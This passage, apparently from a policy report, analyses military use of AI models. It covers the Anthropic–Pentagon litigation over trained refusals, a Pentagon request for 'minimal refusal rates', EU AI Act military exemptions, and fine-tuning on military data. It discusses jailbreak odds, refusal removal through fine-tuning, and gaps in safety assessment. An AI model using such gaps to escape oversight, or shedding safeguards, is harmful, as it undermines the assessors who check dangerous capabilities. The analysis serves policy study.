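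The appeals court majority relied partly on Claude's trained restrictions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, but the possibility of similar refusals in wartime was enough for the appeals court. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the military considered necessary and authorised.

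Mondaq concludes from the decision that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can all count as "manipulation" if they risk denying the government a function. On this reading, a trained refusal that lowers the risk from public users can be a national-security risk when the government is the customer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, the government had raised the possibility that the software contained "red line" restrictions it did not know about. That fear and the worry about dangerous capabilities both rest on the fact that what a developer trains into the weights stays there after delivery, and a customer may not find it without testing.

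Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling for relying on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had dropped its claim of post-delivery interference. The firm asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

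The September ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

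Anthropic's prohibitions applied only to its own models, so a customer with several capable suppliers could avoid them by switching. The military began switching without waiting for the courts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael's estimate in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Michael added that some users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands.

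### A request for fewer refusals

A customer can also ask a developer to change the model's behaviour. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records that the news outlet The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In one document, which expands a two-year agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon asks for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

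It is unclear whether the clause was ever in force. OpenAI says the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to it. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both parties on 6 February 2026, indicates that they agreed that day to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

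The records are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, and OpenAI's own account also supports this. The records are weak evidence that OpenAI agreed. The request concerns the model's propensity to refuse. If a developer met such a request only by reducing refusals, the model would gain no new skills, but the customer would get more use out of its existing ones.

### How much safeguards lower the risk

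People who rely on safeguards can argue that a capability is dangerous only to the extent that someone can use it, and they are largely right about ordinary users. Suppose a model's refusals fail on one harmful request in 100, and a separate filter misses one in 50. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 5,000 gets through. A person who tries once will almost certainly fail, but someone who tries 5,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Access controls help because an operator can close an account long before its owner makes that many attempts.

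Real failures are not independent. A request that misleads the model may also mislead the filter, which makes the protection weaker than the multiplication suggests. Still, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. This covers only what the company and its outside testers had found by the release date, but it gives some reason to think that the safeguards block much of the dangerous help the weights could otherwise give the public.

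Safeguards also work best against the people who would gain most from some of these capabilities. Anthropic's finding on known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, who probably could not steal the weights or retrain a model. Refusals and filters may therefore prevent much of the harm the capability could cause in their hands. A government agency that runs the model on its own network, under a contract with few restrictions, faces far fewer obstacles. Its staff may be trustworthy and well supervised, which also lowers the risk, but that protection comes from the agency rather than the developer.

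An assessor who judges Fable 5.1 safe enough for public use has approved the weights together with Anthropic's filters and account checks. If Anthropic relaxes the filters for a new customer, the assessor has to examine the risk again, even though the weights are the same.

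## What a military exemption removes and what it leaves

If the new customer is an army, the law may not require anyone to examine the risk again. In the EU this depends on Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which excludes certain military, defence and national-security activities from the Act. The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, but the clause on military purposes mentions only systems.

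### "Exclusively" and "in so far"

Under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect member states' powers over national security. A narrower clause excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The last clause excludes systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes.

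"In so far" limits the exclusion to particular activities. If an army and a hospital use the same image-analysis system, the Act covers only the hospital's use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose or use, not on who uses it. A private contractor that gathers intelligence for a state can therefore benefit from the exclusion, and a defence ministry does not qualify automatically.

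The word "exclusively" matters to suppliers with mixed customers. Under *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a company that markets a system for defence and also for civilian or police work must make sure it complies with the Act. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that offers a system for identifying people at a distance to both police forces and security agencies. The firm has to comply, but the Act does not cover an intelligence agency's use of the system for national security.

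The last sentence of the recital is worded less precisely than the article. It says that a civilian system that someone uses for military purposes "should not fall within the scope" of the Act. Read alone, this could mean that a product on general sale is exempt from the Act as soon as one army adopts it. The words "in so far" in the article suggest a narrower meaning, in which only the army's use is exempt. The article should prevail, since a recital can help to interpret a provision but cannot override it.

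Under Recital 24, the Act also applies if someone later uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily. The new user must make sure that the system complies, and the Commission's guidelines require the user to verify this beforehand.

The boundary between national security and police work is harder to find. The EU's Court of Justice defines national security by threats that could seriously destabilise the state or society, such as terrorism, and has held that road safety is not part of it. The Act covers police work and the activities of EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission wants the exclusions read narrowly. But Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points out that EU law defines public security in very similar terms, with the difference lying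 mainly in how serious and immediate the threat is. A supplier cannot know how serious or immediate that threat will be when it puts a product on sale.

Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers that serve both kinds of customer to need at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 does not seem to require this, because a single compliant system could serve both. A supplier would need a second one only if a security agency wanted something the Act forbids or makes too burdensome.

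### Whether the exclusion reaches models

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers of AI systems and, separately, to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". The military clause mentions only systems, but the research exclusions in the same article mention "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer can infer from this difference that the legislators left models out of the military clause deliberately. On this reading, an army's system can be exempt while the developer of the model inside it still has duties.

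The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* supports the textual reading. It explains that the rules for a system depend on the context of use, but the rules for a model apply "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use". The statement does not mention armies, and it is guidance that only the Court of Justice could turn into settled law.

The opposite reading relies on the general clause about national security, which is not limited to systems. A government could argue that training a model for its army falls outside Union law. It could also argue that it cannot keep sole responsibility for national security if Commission officials can demand the test results of a secret military model.

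This argument is weak for a model on general sale. Requiring a developer to test a commercial product does not determine how any state defends itself, and the developer would have the same duty if no army bought the product. The argument is much stronger for a model that only a ministry will ever have.

### The duties of model providers

Articles 51 to 55 of the Act contain most of the rules for general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

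Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise providers to estimate the compute before the large pretraining run begins. A developer that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists or has any customers.

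Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

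The Commission expects the risk assessment to start with the large pretraining run and continue throughout the model's life. It also treats everything the provider later makes from that run as the same model. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in spring 2026 would therefore count as one model under the Act, and the provider could not rely on the weaker version's test results.

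A provider can try to show that its model does not belong in the class by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. In keeping with the distinction between hazard and risk, the provider may not argue that safeguards make the model safe. In the Commission's view, filters and similar measures can count towards the provider's duty to mitigate the risk, but they do not take the model out of the class.

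The provider does the testing itself, and the Commission's AI Office supervises it. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.

These duties do not follow capability perfectly. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not count, however much compute its developer used. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that this leaves a gap for ESM3, a biology model with possible uses in weapons development, because the current rules do not seem to allow anyone to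 classify it as a systemic-risk model. A dangerous specialised model can therefore fall outside these duties without any military exemption.

### Four cases

The table assumes a general-purpose model above the AI Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. "Nobody" means nobody under the Act, though a ministry may have its own procedures.

| Case | Who assesses the model | Who assesses the military use | When |
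|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to everyone, including armies | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Nobody | From the start of pretraining |
| The same model, altered by a ministry | The developer, for the original; usually nobody, for the alteration | Nobody | Before the alteration |
| Built only for a ministry | Disputed if a company supplies it; unclear if the ministry trains it for itself | Nobody | From the start of pretraining, if the duties apply |
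| Military model later sold to civilians | The provider, at the latest when it enters the civilian market | Nobody | Possibly years after training |

Suppose a company trains a model and sells it to banks, hospitals and two armies. The company must notify the Commission, test the model and protect the weights. These duties arise from the model's properties and its presence on the EU market, so the sales to the armies do not reduce them. If the model can write exploits, the company can discover this through testing before any army asks about buying it.

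The exemption removes any duty under the Act to examine how armies use the model. An army could loosen the model's filters or connect it to classified databases. The provider might also make a special version for the army. The Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model, so the provider would arguably have to keep assessing that version too, though a government might invoke the national-security clause.

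This may well be the most common of the four cases. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, describes dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, as one of the largest categories that armed forces buy. Vogiatzoglou doubts that developing systems solely for national security would be worthwhile as a way to avoid the Act.

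Suppose a defence ministry copies a model's weights onto its own network and fine-tunes them. The resulting system stays exempt from the EU AI Act as long as its purpose is exclusively military, because Article 2(3) covers systems used "with or without modification". The Act's rules for general-purpose models rarely apply to the ministry's changes either, since the Commission normally treats an outside modifier as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Even above that threshold, it is unclear whether the ministry places the modified model on the market if it uses it only in its own exempt system. The developer's test results remain useful for the capabilities the model already had, but they cannot cover what the ministry added.

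When a model is built only for a ministry, whether the duties of Article 55 apply depends on who trains it. If a company trains the model and installs it on the ministry's servers, the sale fits one of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, which is copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. On the textual reading, the company has all the Article 55 duties. But the government's national security argument is also strongest in this case, so the company cannot be sure that they apply.

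If the ministry trains the model itself, it doesn't supply the model commercially, but the model may still count as placed on the market. According to the European Commission, this happens when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, which includes using it for the first time itself. It is unclear whether this applies when the system is exempt. The ministry could argue that an exempt system cannot trigger any duties. If legislators repealed the military clause, that argument would fail, and the model could come under Article 55 unless the general national security clause still excluded it.

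The Act applies to a system built only for military purposes once it is sold to civilians. Until then, the system will not have gone through the Act's conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the rules on matters such as data and cybersecurity. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, who argues that assessment at this point comes too late. Regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model, or what assumptions it made.

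Ajanovic's objection is stronger for data than for capabilities. The origin of classified training data is hard to reconstruct years later, but a skilled team with the weights can still test what the model can do. The team will find it harder to decide what to look for, because the training data would have suggested which unusual skills to test. The ministry will also have used the model for years without the results of that test.

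Transfers from military to civilian use may also be hard to track. Besliu describes EU-GUARDIAN, a project with €13.5 million of EU defence funding to automate responses to cyber incidents on military networks. The Spanish company Indra, which also offers AI for civilian infrastructure, leads the project. Besliu does not report that the project's technology has reached civilian customers, but she notes that no single EU institution has authority to track such systems once a project ends.

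The European Commission proposed postponing the conformity rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late. The amendment, which took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules until December 2027 for sensitive areas such as law enforcement, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The exemption therefore matters most for models that only a ministry ever has, because no civilian sale requires the developer to test them. Developers have to test models on general sale for civilian customers anyway, so the exemption matters least there.

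### Adding up the risk

A model's total risk is the sum of the risks from each class of use:

R = Σₖ P(harm | c, aₖ, sₖ)

Here k stands for a class of use, such as civilian use. The model's capability is c, while aₖ is the access that people in that class have, and sₖ is the safeguards that apply to them. The capability has no subscript because everyone has the same weights. (Once a ministry fine-tunes its copy, the capability differs between classes too.)

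The figures in this example are invented. They give the chance of serious harm in a year.

| Class of use | Actual risk | What the assessor sees if defence is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Defence use | 0.5% | – |
| Stolen weights | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Total | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The exemption halves the risk that the assessor sees but leaves the total at 1.0 per cent. If the law allowed only models with a risk below 0.7 per cent on the market, the assessor would now approve a model that it should have rejected. (The total is a simple sum of the three risks. If they are independent, the exact chance of at least one harm is 0.997 per cent.)

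The figure the assessor sees could be even lower, because a thief can steal the weights from the ministry as well as from the developer. If a quarter of the theft risk came from the ministry's servers and the assessor could not inspect them, the figure would be only 0.4 per cent.

Better filters on civilian products can lower the total risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, but leaving a dangerous capability out of the model during training reduces all three risks.

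The total risk stays the same only if the exemption changes no one's behaviour. If the ministry's own strict rules cut the defence risk to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to 0.6 per cent. If the developer instead uses the exemption to deliver a version with fewer safeguards, and the defence risk rises to 0.8 per cent, the total becomes 1.3 per cent. The civilian assessor sees 0.5 per cent in both cases. Whether a military exemption is dangerous therefore depends heavily on what the ministry does in place of the civilian rules.

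### The legal case for the exemption

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has only the powers its members have given it, so its legislators could not simply decide to supervise national intelligence services. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act cites this article and adds that national-security work has its own operational needs and national rules. For military uses, it also cites the special position of defence policy in the EU treaties and describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

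This division makes practical sense because the rules of war cover questions that a product-safety law does not, such as whom a soldier may attack and how much harm to civilians is excessive. A civilian regulator would also need access to secret plans and networks to judge a military system properly, and each additional person with access could leak secrets.

But Article 4(2) does not clearly justify an exclusion as broad as the Act's. Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with the Court of Justice's 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, which limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activities. The Act also exempts private companies. The Court has also held that a state cannot set EU law aside merely by adopting a measure to protect national security. A future judgment could therefore narrow the exclusion, particularly for commercial suppliers.

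Other laws still apply. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU data-protection law still covers personal data that private companies collected before a security agency received it, and that the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. These laws can protect people from unlawful surveillance, but they do not require anyone to find out whether a model can design a weapon.

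### Weapons reviews and procurement tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the closest thing to a safety assessment in the law of war. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty begins before anyone uses the weapon.

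If an army wanted to build a general-purpose model into a system that proposes targets, its reviewers would ask whether the system can distinguish soldiers from civilians, how often it fails, and whether commanders can limit its effects. A general test of the model's dangerous capabilities might not cover these questions. The reviewers could also address the reliability concern that Anthropic raised with the Pentagon.

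However, the review concerns the weapon's normal or expected use. The drafters of Article 36 recorded that a state does not have to foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. The reviewers of the targeting system would have no reason to check whether the same weights could help someone make a pathogen. If the army used the model only to translate documents or order spare parts, it would probably not count as a weapon, so Article 36 would not require a review.

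Cyber operations are a partial exception. If an army acquires a model to break into enemy networks, the model may count as a means of warfare, and the reviewers would have to examine its ability to find and exploit flaws. That is a general capability, but they would examine it because the army plans to use it.

Armed forces also test what they buy. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX was sceptical because military AI systems keep changing and would need continuous monitoring to meet civilian requirements.

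Even good procurement tests usually follow the buyer's requirements. If a navy buys a model to schedule ship repairs, its testers will check the schedules, the system's security and how it performs when the network fails. They may learn a lot about reliability in real conditions, which developers' tests often miss. But they will not discover that the model can also write exploits unless someone has added dangerous capabilities to the requirements.

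A defence ministry has experts and classified information that a civilian assessor lacks, and could test a model against realistic copies of its own networks. Romansky writes that even military AI developed in-house would use the same techniques as civilian AI, so the ministry could start from the tests that civilian developers already run. Article 2(3) allows this but does not require the ministry to test or to tell anyone the results.

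## Fine-tuning on military data

Fine-tuning a model on military text changes its weights. If a defence ministry tests a model before buying it and then fine-tunes it, the test results describe a different model from the one it uses.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can add knowledge, such as the range of a radar that no public document mentions. It can make an existing skill more reliable, such as writing orders in an army's standard format. It can also change what the model refuses, so that the model answers a question about explosives that it used to decline.

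An assessor needs to know whether fine-tuning added knowledge, sharpened an existing skill, or changed what the model refuses to do. If it added knowledge, the model has a new capability that no test of the original model could have found. If it sharpened a skill, the original model already had part of that skill, and a good test should have detected it. If it only changed refusals, it added no capability.

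A higher score after fine-tuning could come from any of these changes. To find out which, a researcher has to help the original model in various ways and see whether its score then matches the fine-tuned model's.

| What fine-tuning changed | Original model | Original model with help | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Fails | Succeeds only with the missing facts in the prompt | Succeeds without them |
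| A skill | Succeeds occasionally | Succeeds with worked examples or many attempts | Usually succeeds at the first attempt |
| Refusals | Declines | Succeeds in a version without refusals | Succeeds |

Suppose the original model completes a task in 5 per cent of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96 per cent. If fine-tuning raises the success rate to 60 per cent, users will notice a large improvement, but the model could already do the task before fine-tuning. More attempts help much less with a fact the model has never seen, unless it can guess the answer.

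Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. Suppose the original model answers 60 per cent of a set of military questions and gets 70 per cent of those right, for a score of 42 per cent. After fine-tuning, it answers 95 per cent and gets 72 per cent of those right, for a score of 68 per cent. Almost all of the gain comes from fewer refusals, provided the questions it used to refuse were no harder than the rest.

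Fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of the expected answers, which can raise its test score without making it more useful. A careful researcher therefore trains a second copy of the model on questions in the same style about unrelated facts, and counts as new knowledge only the amount by which the first copy improves more than the second.

### EdgeRunner 20B

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), published by the company EdgeRunner AI in October 2025, is one of the few public studies of a model fine-tuned for military work. The researchers started from gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, and trained it on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They wanted a model that could run on a laptop without a network connection, because an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the link to it in wartime.

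The records are questions and answers that other language models wrote. One model summarised each document, and a second wrote questions and answers from the summary and a section of the document. A third graded these, corrected those with minor faults and discarded the worst. The company carried out more than 40 full training runs, and the run that produced EdgeRunner 20B went through the records ten times.

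FitzGerald and colleagues then compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5, at the time one of the strongest models available, on four sets of military questions. Each model answered at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much text it generates before answering. A separate language model graded the answers.

| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
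| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner 20B better |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner 20B better | EdgeRunner 20B better |

A tie means that chance could explain the difference. The company concludes that its model "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 apart from the two losses, but a tie on a small test is weak evidence of equality. At medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 32 per cent more errors than GPT-5 on the medic questions and 39 per cent more on the cyber questions, and both results count as ties. On the 5,000-question set, which is more informative, it made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort.

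The same company built the model and the tests, so the results need outside confirmation. It made three of the four test sets with an adapted version of the pipeline that generated the training data. Three US Army officers checked these questions, and the company removed close overlaps between training and test data, but a test question can still cover the same fact as a differently worded training question. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch, and EdgeRunner 20B has no significant win on them, though with only 142 questions the test may be too small to show one.

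Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because the company keeps the test sets secret for national security reasons and publishes only relative error rates. US service members and civil servants can ask to audit the data.

FitzGerald and colleagues also compared EdgeRunner 20B with its base model on six public tests in areas such as science, mathematics and following instructions. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a significant loss, on school mathematics at low effort. That loss may not be real, because at the 5 per cent significance level they used, chance would produce about one significant difference in that many comparisons. Fine-tuning seems to have preserved the base model's general abilities. This supports the claim that capabilities stay in the weights, although none of the six tests measures dangerous capabilities.

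The study does not give the original gpt-oss-20b's score on the military questions, so it cannot show how much fine-tuning added. FitzGerald and colleagues describe their aim as "knowledge injection", and the results got worse when they added worked reasoning to the training data. But training for eight passes through the records instead of one, with everything else the same, did not improve the score on the 5,000 questions. Either the model learned nearly everything in the first pass, or it had already learned much of the material before fine-tuning. OpenAI's training data could well have included military doctrine from public websites.

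The study also gives little information about dangerous capabilities. Sample questions include how artillery units should respond to enemy fire while the enemy is disrupting their electronics, and how a medic should prevent disease in a deployed unit. The cyber questions cover subjects such as compliance, incident response and mission planning, so a model could answer them well without being able to break into a computer.

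### The plan to train on classified data

The Pentagon wants to let AI companies train models on classified data. MIT Technology Review reported the plan in March 2026, citing a US defence official, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Some commercial models were already used in classified environments, for example to help analyse targets in Iran, but they only read classified documents and were not trained on them.

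Under the plan, a copy of the company's model would be trained in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a security clearance. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants, because both had recently signed agreements with the Pentagon.

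Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department used the same model, staff could receive information they lacked the clearance to see, according to Engadget. Training spreads information across the model's weights without recording who is allowed to see it.

Retrieval-augmented generation avoids this problem. The system looks up documents when someone asks a question, so it can check whether that person may see them before giving them to the model with the prompt. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that Brian Raymond, chief executive of Unstructured, recommends the method for this reason. The Pentagon could also train a separate copy of the model for each clearance level, but then an assessor would have several sets of weights to test.

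It is unclear whether training on classified data has begun. In September 2026, Vincent reported on the Pentagon's use of "military-tuned" models, a phrase that could mean retraining or only special settings. AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, an article by a US Army programme manager, describes such work as already under way but names no system. The process it outlines begins with unclassified military text and continues with classified data on an isolated network. Analysts with clearance then correct and rank the model's answers.

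The same article claims that carefully selecting the data ensures that a model knows only what its trainers want. This is doubtful for any model that starts from a commercial one. EdgeRunner 20B scored about as well as its base model on the general tests, so fine-tuning on military text had not replaced what the model had already learned.

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies also leave it unclear whether models are fine-tuned on military data. Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* reports that Anthropic said it would develop prototypes "built on" Defense Department data, which could mean that the models learn from the data or only read it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents about the contracts with these four companies, many of them heavily redacted.

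### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. The published accounts do not show that anyone changed the weights of either, although the names suggest special military models.

The Department of War's announcement of ChatGPT Mil describes it as "tailored to warfighter needs" and lists chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. Its announcement of Grok for Government lists several reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable "playbooks". Neither announcement mentions retraining, and most of the listed features belong to the system around the model, so a company can usually add them without changing the model's weights.

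Security requirements also gave the companies a reason, unrelated to military skills, to make separate versions. Both products had to meet a standard for sensitive but unclassified data, Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on a version of ChatGPT for such data began in February. ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data in its own environment and does not train models on them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The soldiers' documents should therefore not alter the weights.

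A military version can be less useful than the civilian one. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents, and that 20 minutes' work at home with Claude would take four hours on government systems. Missing tools could cause much of such a gap even if the underlying model were just as capable, so an assessor who tested a model only through GenAI.mil might underestimate it.

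The Pentagon asked OpenAI to make a model refuse fewer requests, which could require retraining it. OpenAI told Biddle that it never agreed to this.

### How the assessor loses sight of the model

Suppose a developer tests a model in March and gives a copy to a ministry, which fine-tunes it in June. An assessor needs the new weights, or at least permission to query the new model, to find out what has changed. The training data would also help the assessor decide what to test for. The ministry may classify all of this.

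The developer may know little more than the public about how a fine-tuned model performs. Under the Pentagon's plan, few company employees would see the classified data, so the people who ran the first tests could not easily repeat them. The Intercept (2026) reports that all four companies' agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, under which they advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. A company can give such advice without learning how the fine-tuned model performs.

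Test questions can be secret too. FitzGerald and colleagues mention JointStaffBench, a set of questions on US joint military publications. People outside the military cannot see the full version, so they cannot judge whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the test is poor.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A model trained on secrets might reveal them to a persistent questioner, and test questions could show an enemy what an army worries about. But an assessor with a security clearance could still run the same tests for dangerous capabilities before and after fine-tuning, and publish only the change. EdgeRunner AI's study shows that this is possible, since it reports relative error rates without revealing its test sets or absolute scores.

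Officials could also be more open about how they test. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon should have acknowledged more plainly that it works, or will work, with the four companies to understand their testing. He said that while running the center, he had discussed testing publicly without revealing anything sensitive.

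### The one-third rule

Even without a military exemption, EU law would rarely require a new assessment after fine-tuning, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

EdgeRunner 20B shows how far below this limit fine-tuning can be. A common estimate of training compute is

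C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens. gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters but uses only about 3.6 billion of them for any one token. FitzGerald and colleagues do not report how many tokens their data contain. If each record has 1,000 tokens, the total is 1.6 billion, and one pass takes

6 × (3.6 × 10^9) × (1.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

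Ten passes therefore take about 3.5 × 10^20.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss implies that training the base model took roughly 210,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total was about 3 × 10^23 operations. A third of that, 10^23 operations, is nearly 300 times the compute for all ten passes.

The result does not depend much on the assumed length of the records. If every record filled the 4,096 tokens of a training sequence, the ten passes would still use only about a seventieth of the limit. With records of 1,000 tokens, the company would have to go through its data about 2,900 times to reach it. (The estimate leaves out the compute for writing the questions and answers, which is unlikely to close so large a gap.)

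A company that did the same work in the EU for civilian customers would therefore not normally become a model provider. Even if it did, its duties would be light, because the base model is about 30 times below the threshold for systemic risk. Repealing the military exemption would not change either point.

There are practical reasons for a high compute limit. Many companies fine-tune models for tasks such as customer service, and fully assessing each version would be expensive and reveal little. A company can also estimate compute in advance, whereas a rule based on the data's content would require someone to decide which content is dangerous.

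But compute is a poor measure of what a well-chosen dataset adds. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained without certain biological material resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of it. Assuming 1,000 tokens per record, EdgeRunner AI's ten passes covered 16 billion tokens, more than 50 times as many. A ministry with a large archive could fine-tune on far more tokens than *Deep Ignorance* tested and still be well below the Commission's limit.

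### When the purpose comes first

Fine-tuning on military data poses a difficulty for the argument against exemptions, which assumes that a dangerous capability exists before anyone knows what the model will be used for. A ministry that fine-tunes a model chooses a purpose first and then selects data to suit it, so the new capability comes last. EdgeRunner AI is also experimenting with pretraining on its own military texts. A model trained entirely on such texts would have a military purpose before it had any capabilities.

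Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the claim that capabilities arise in training is still literally true. It is less clear how many military capabilities arise only during fine-tuning. Khlaaf and colleagues' view that armed forces need to specialise commercial models is plausible where the models need facts that only a ministry has. EdgeRunner AI's results cannot confirm that view without a score for the original model to compare them with.

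Testing the base model is still necessary, because if it can write exploits, a version fine-tuned on supply manuals probably can too. But it is not sufficient, and how much testing misses depends on what the fine-tuning does. If fine-tuning sharpens a skill or removes refusals, an assessor can largely predict the effect by fine-tuning a copy on similar unclassified data. Nobody outside the ministry can do this when the fine-tuning adds secret facts, so someone with access has to test the model again afterwards.

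A rule based on purpose could work well here, because whoever fine-tunes a model for an army knows what it is for and has the data. A duty to test the model at that point would take effect when the new capability appears. The AI Act exempts military uses, so a ministry would have to impose this duty on itself.

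## Models used inside the developer before or without release

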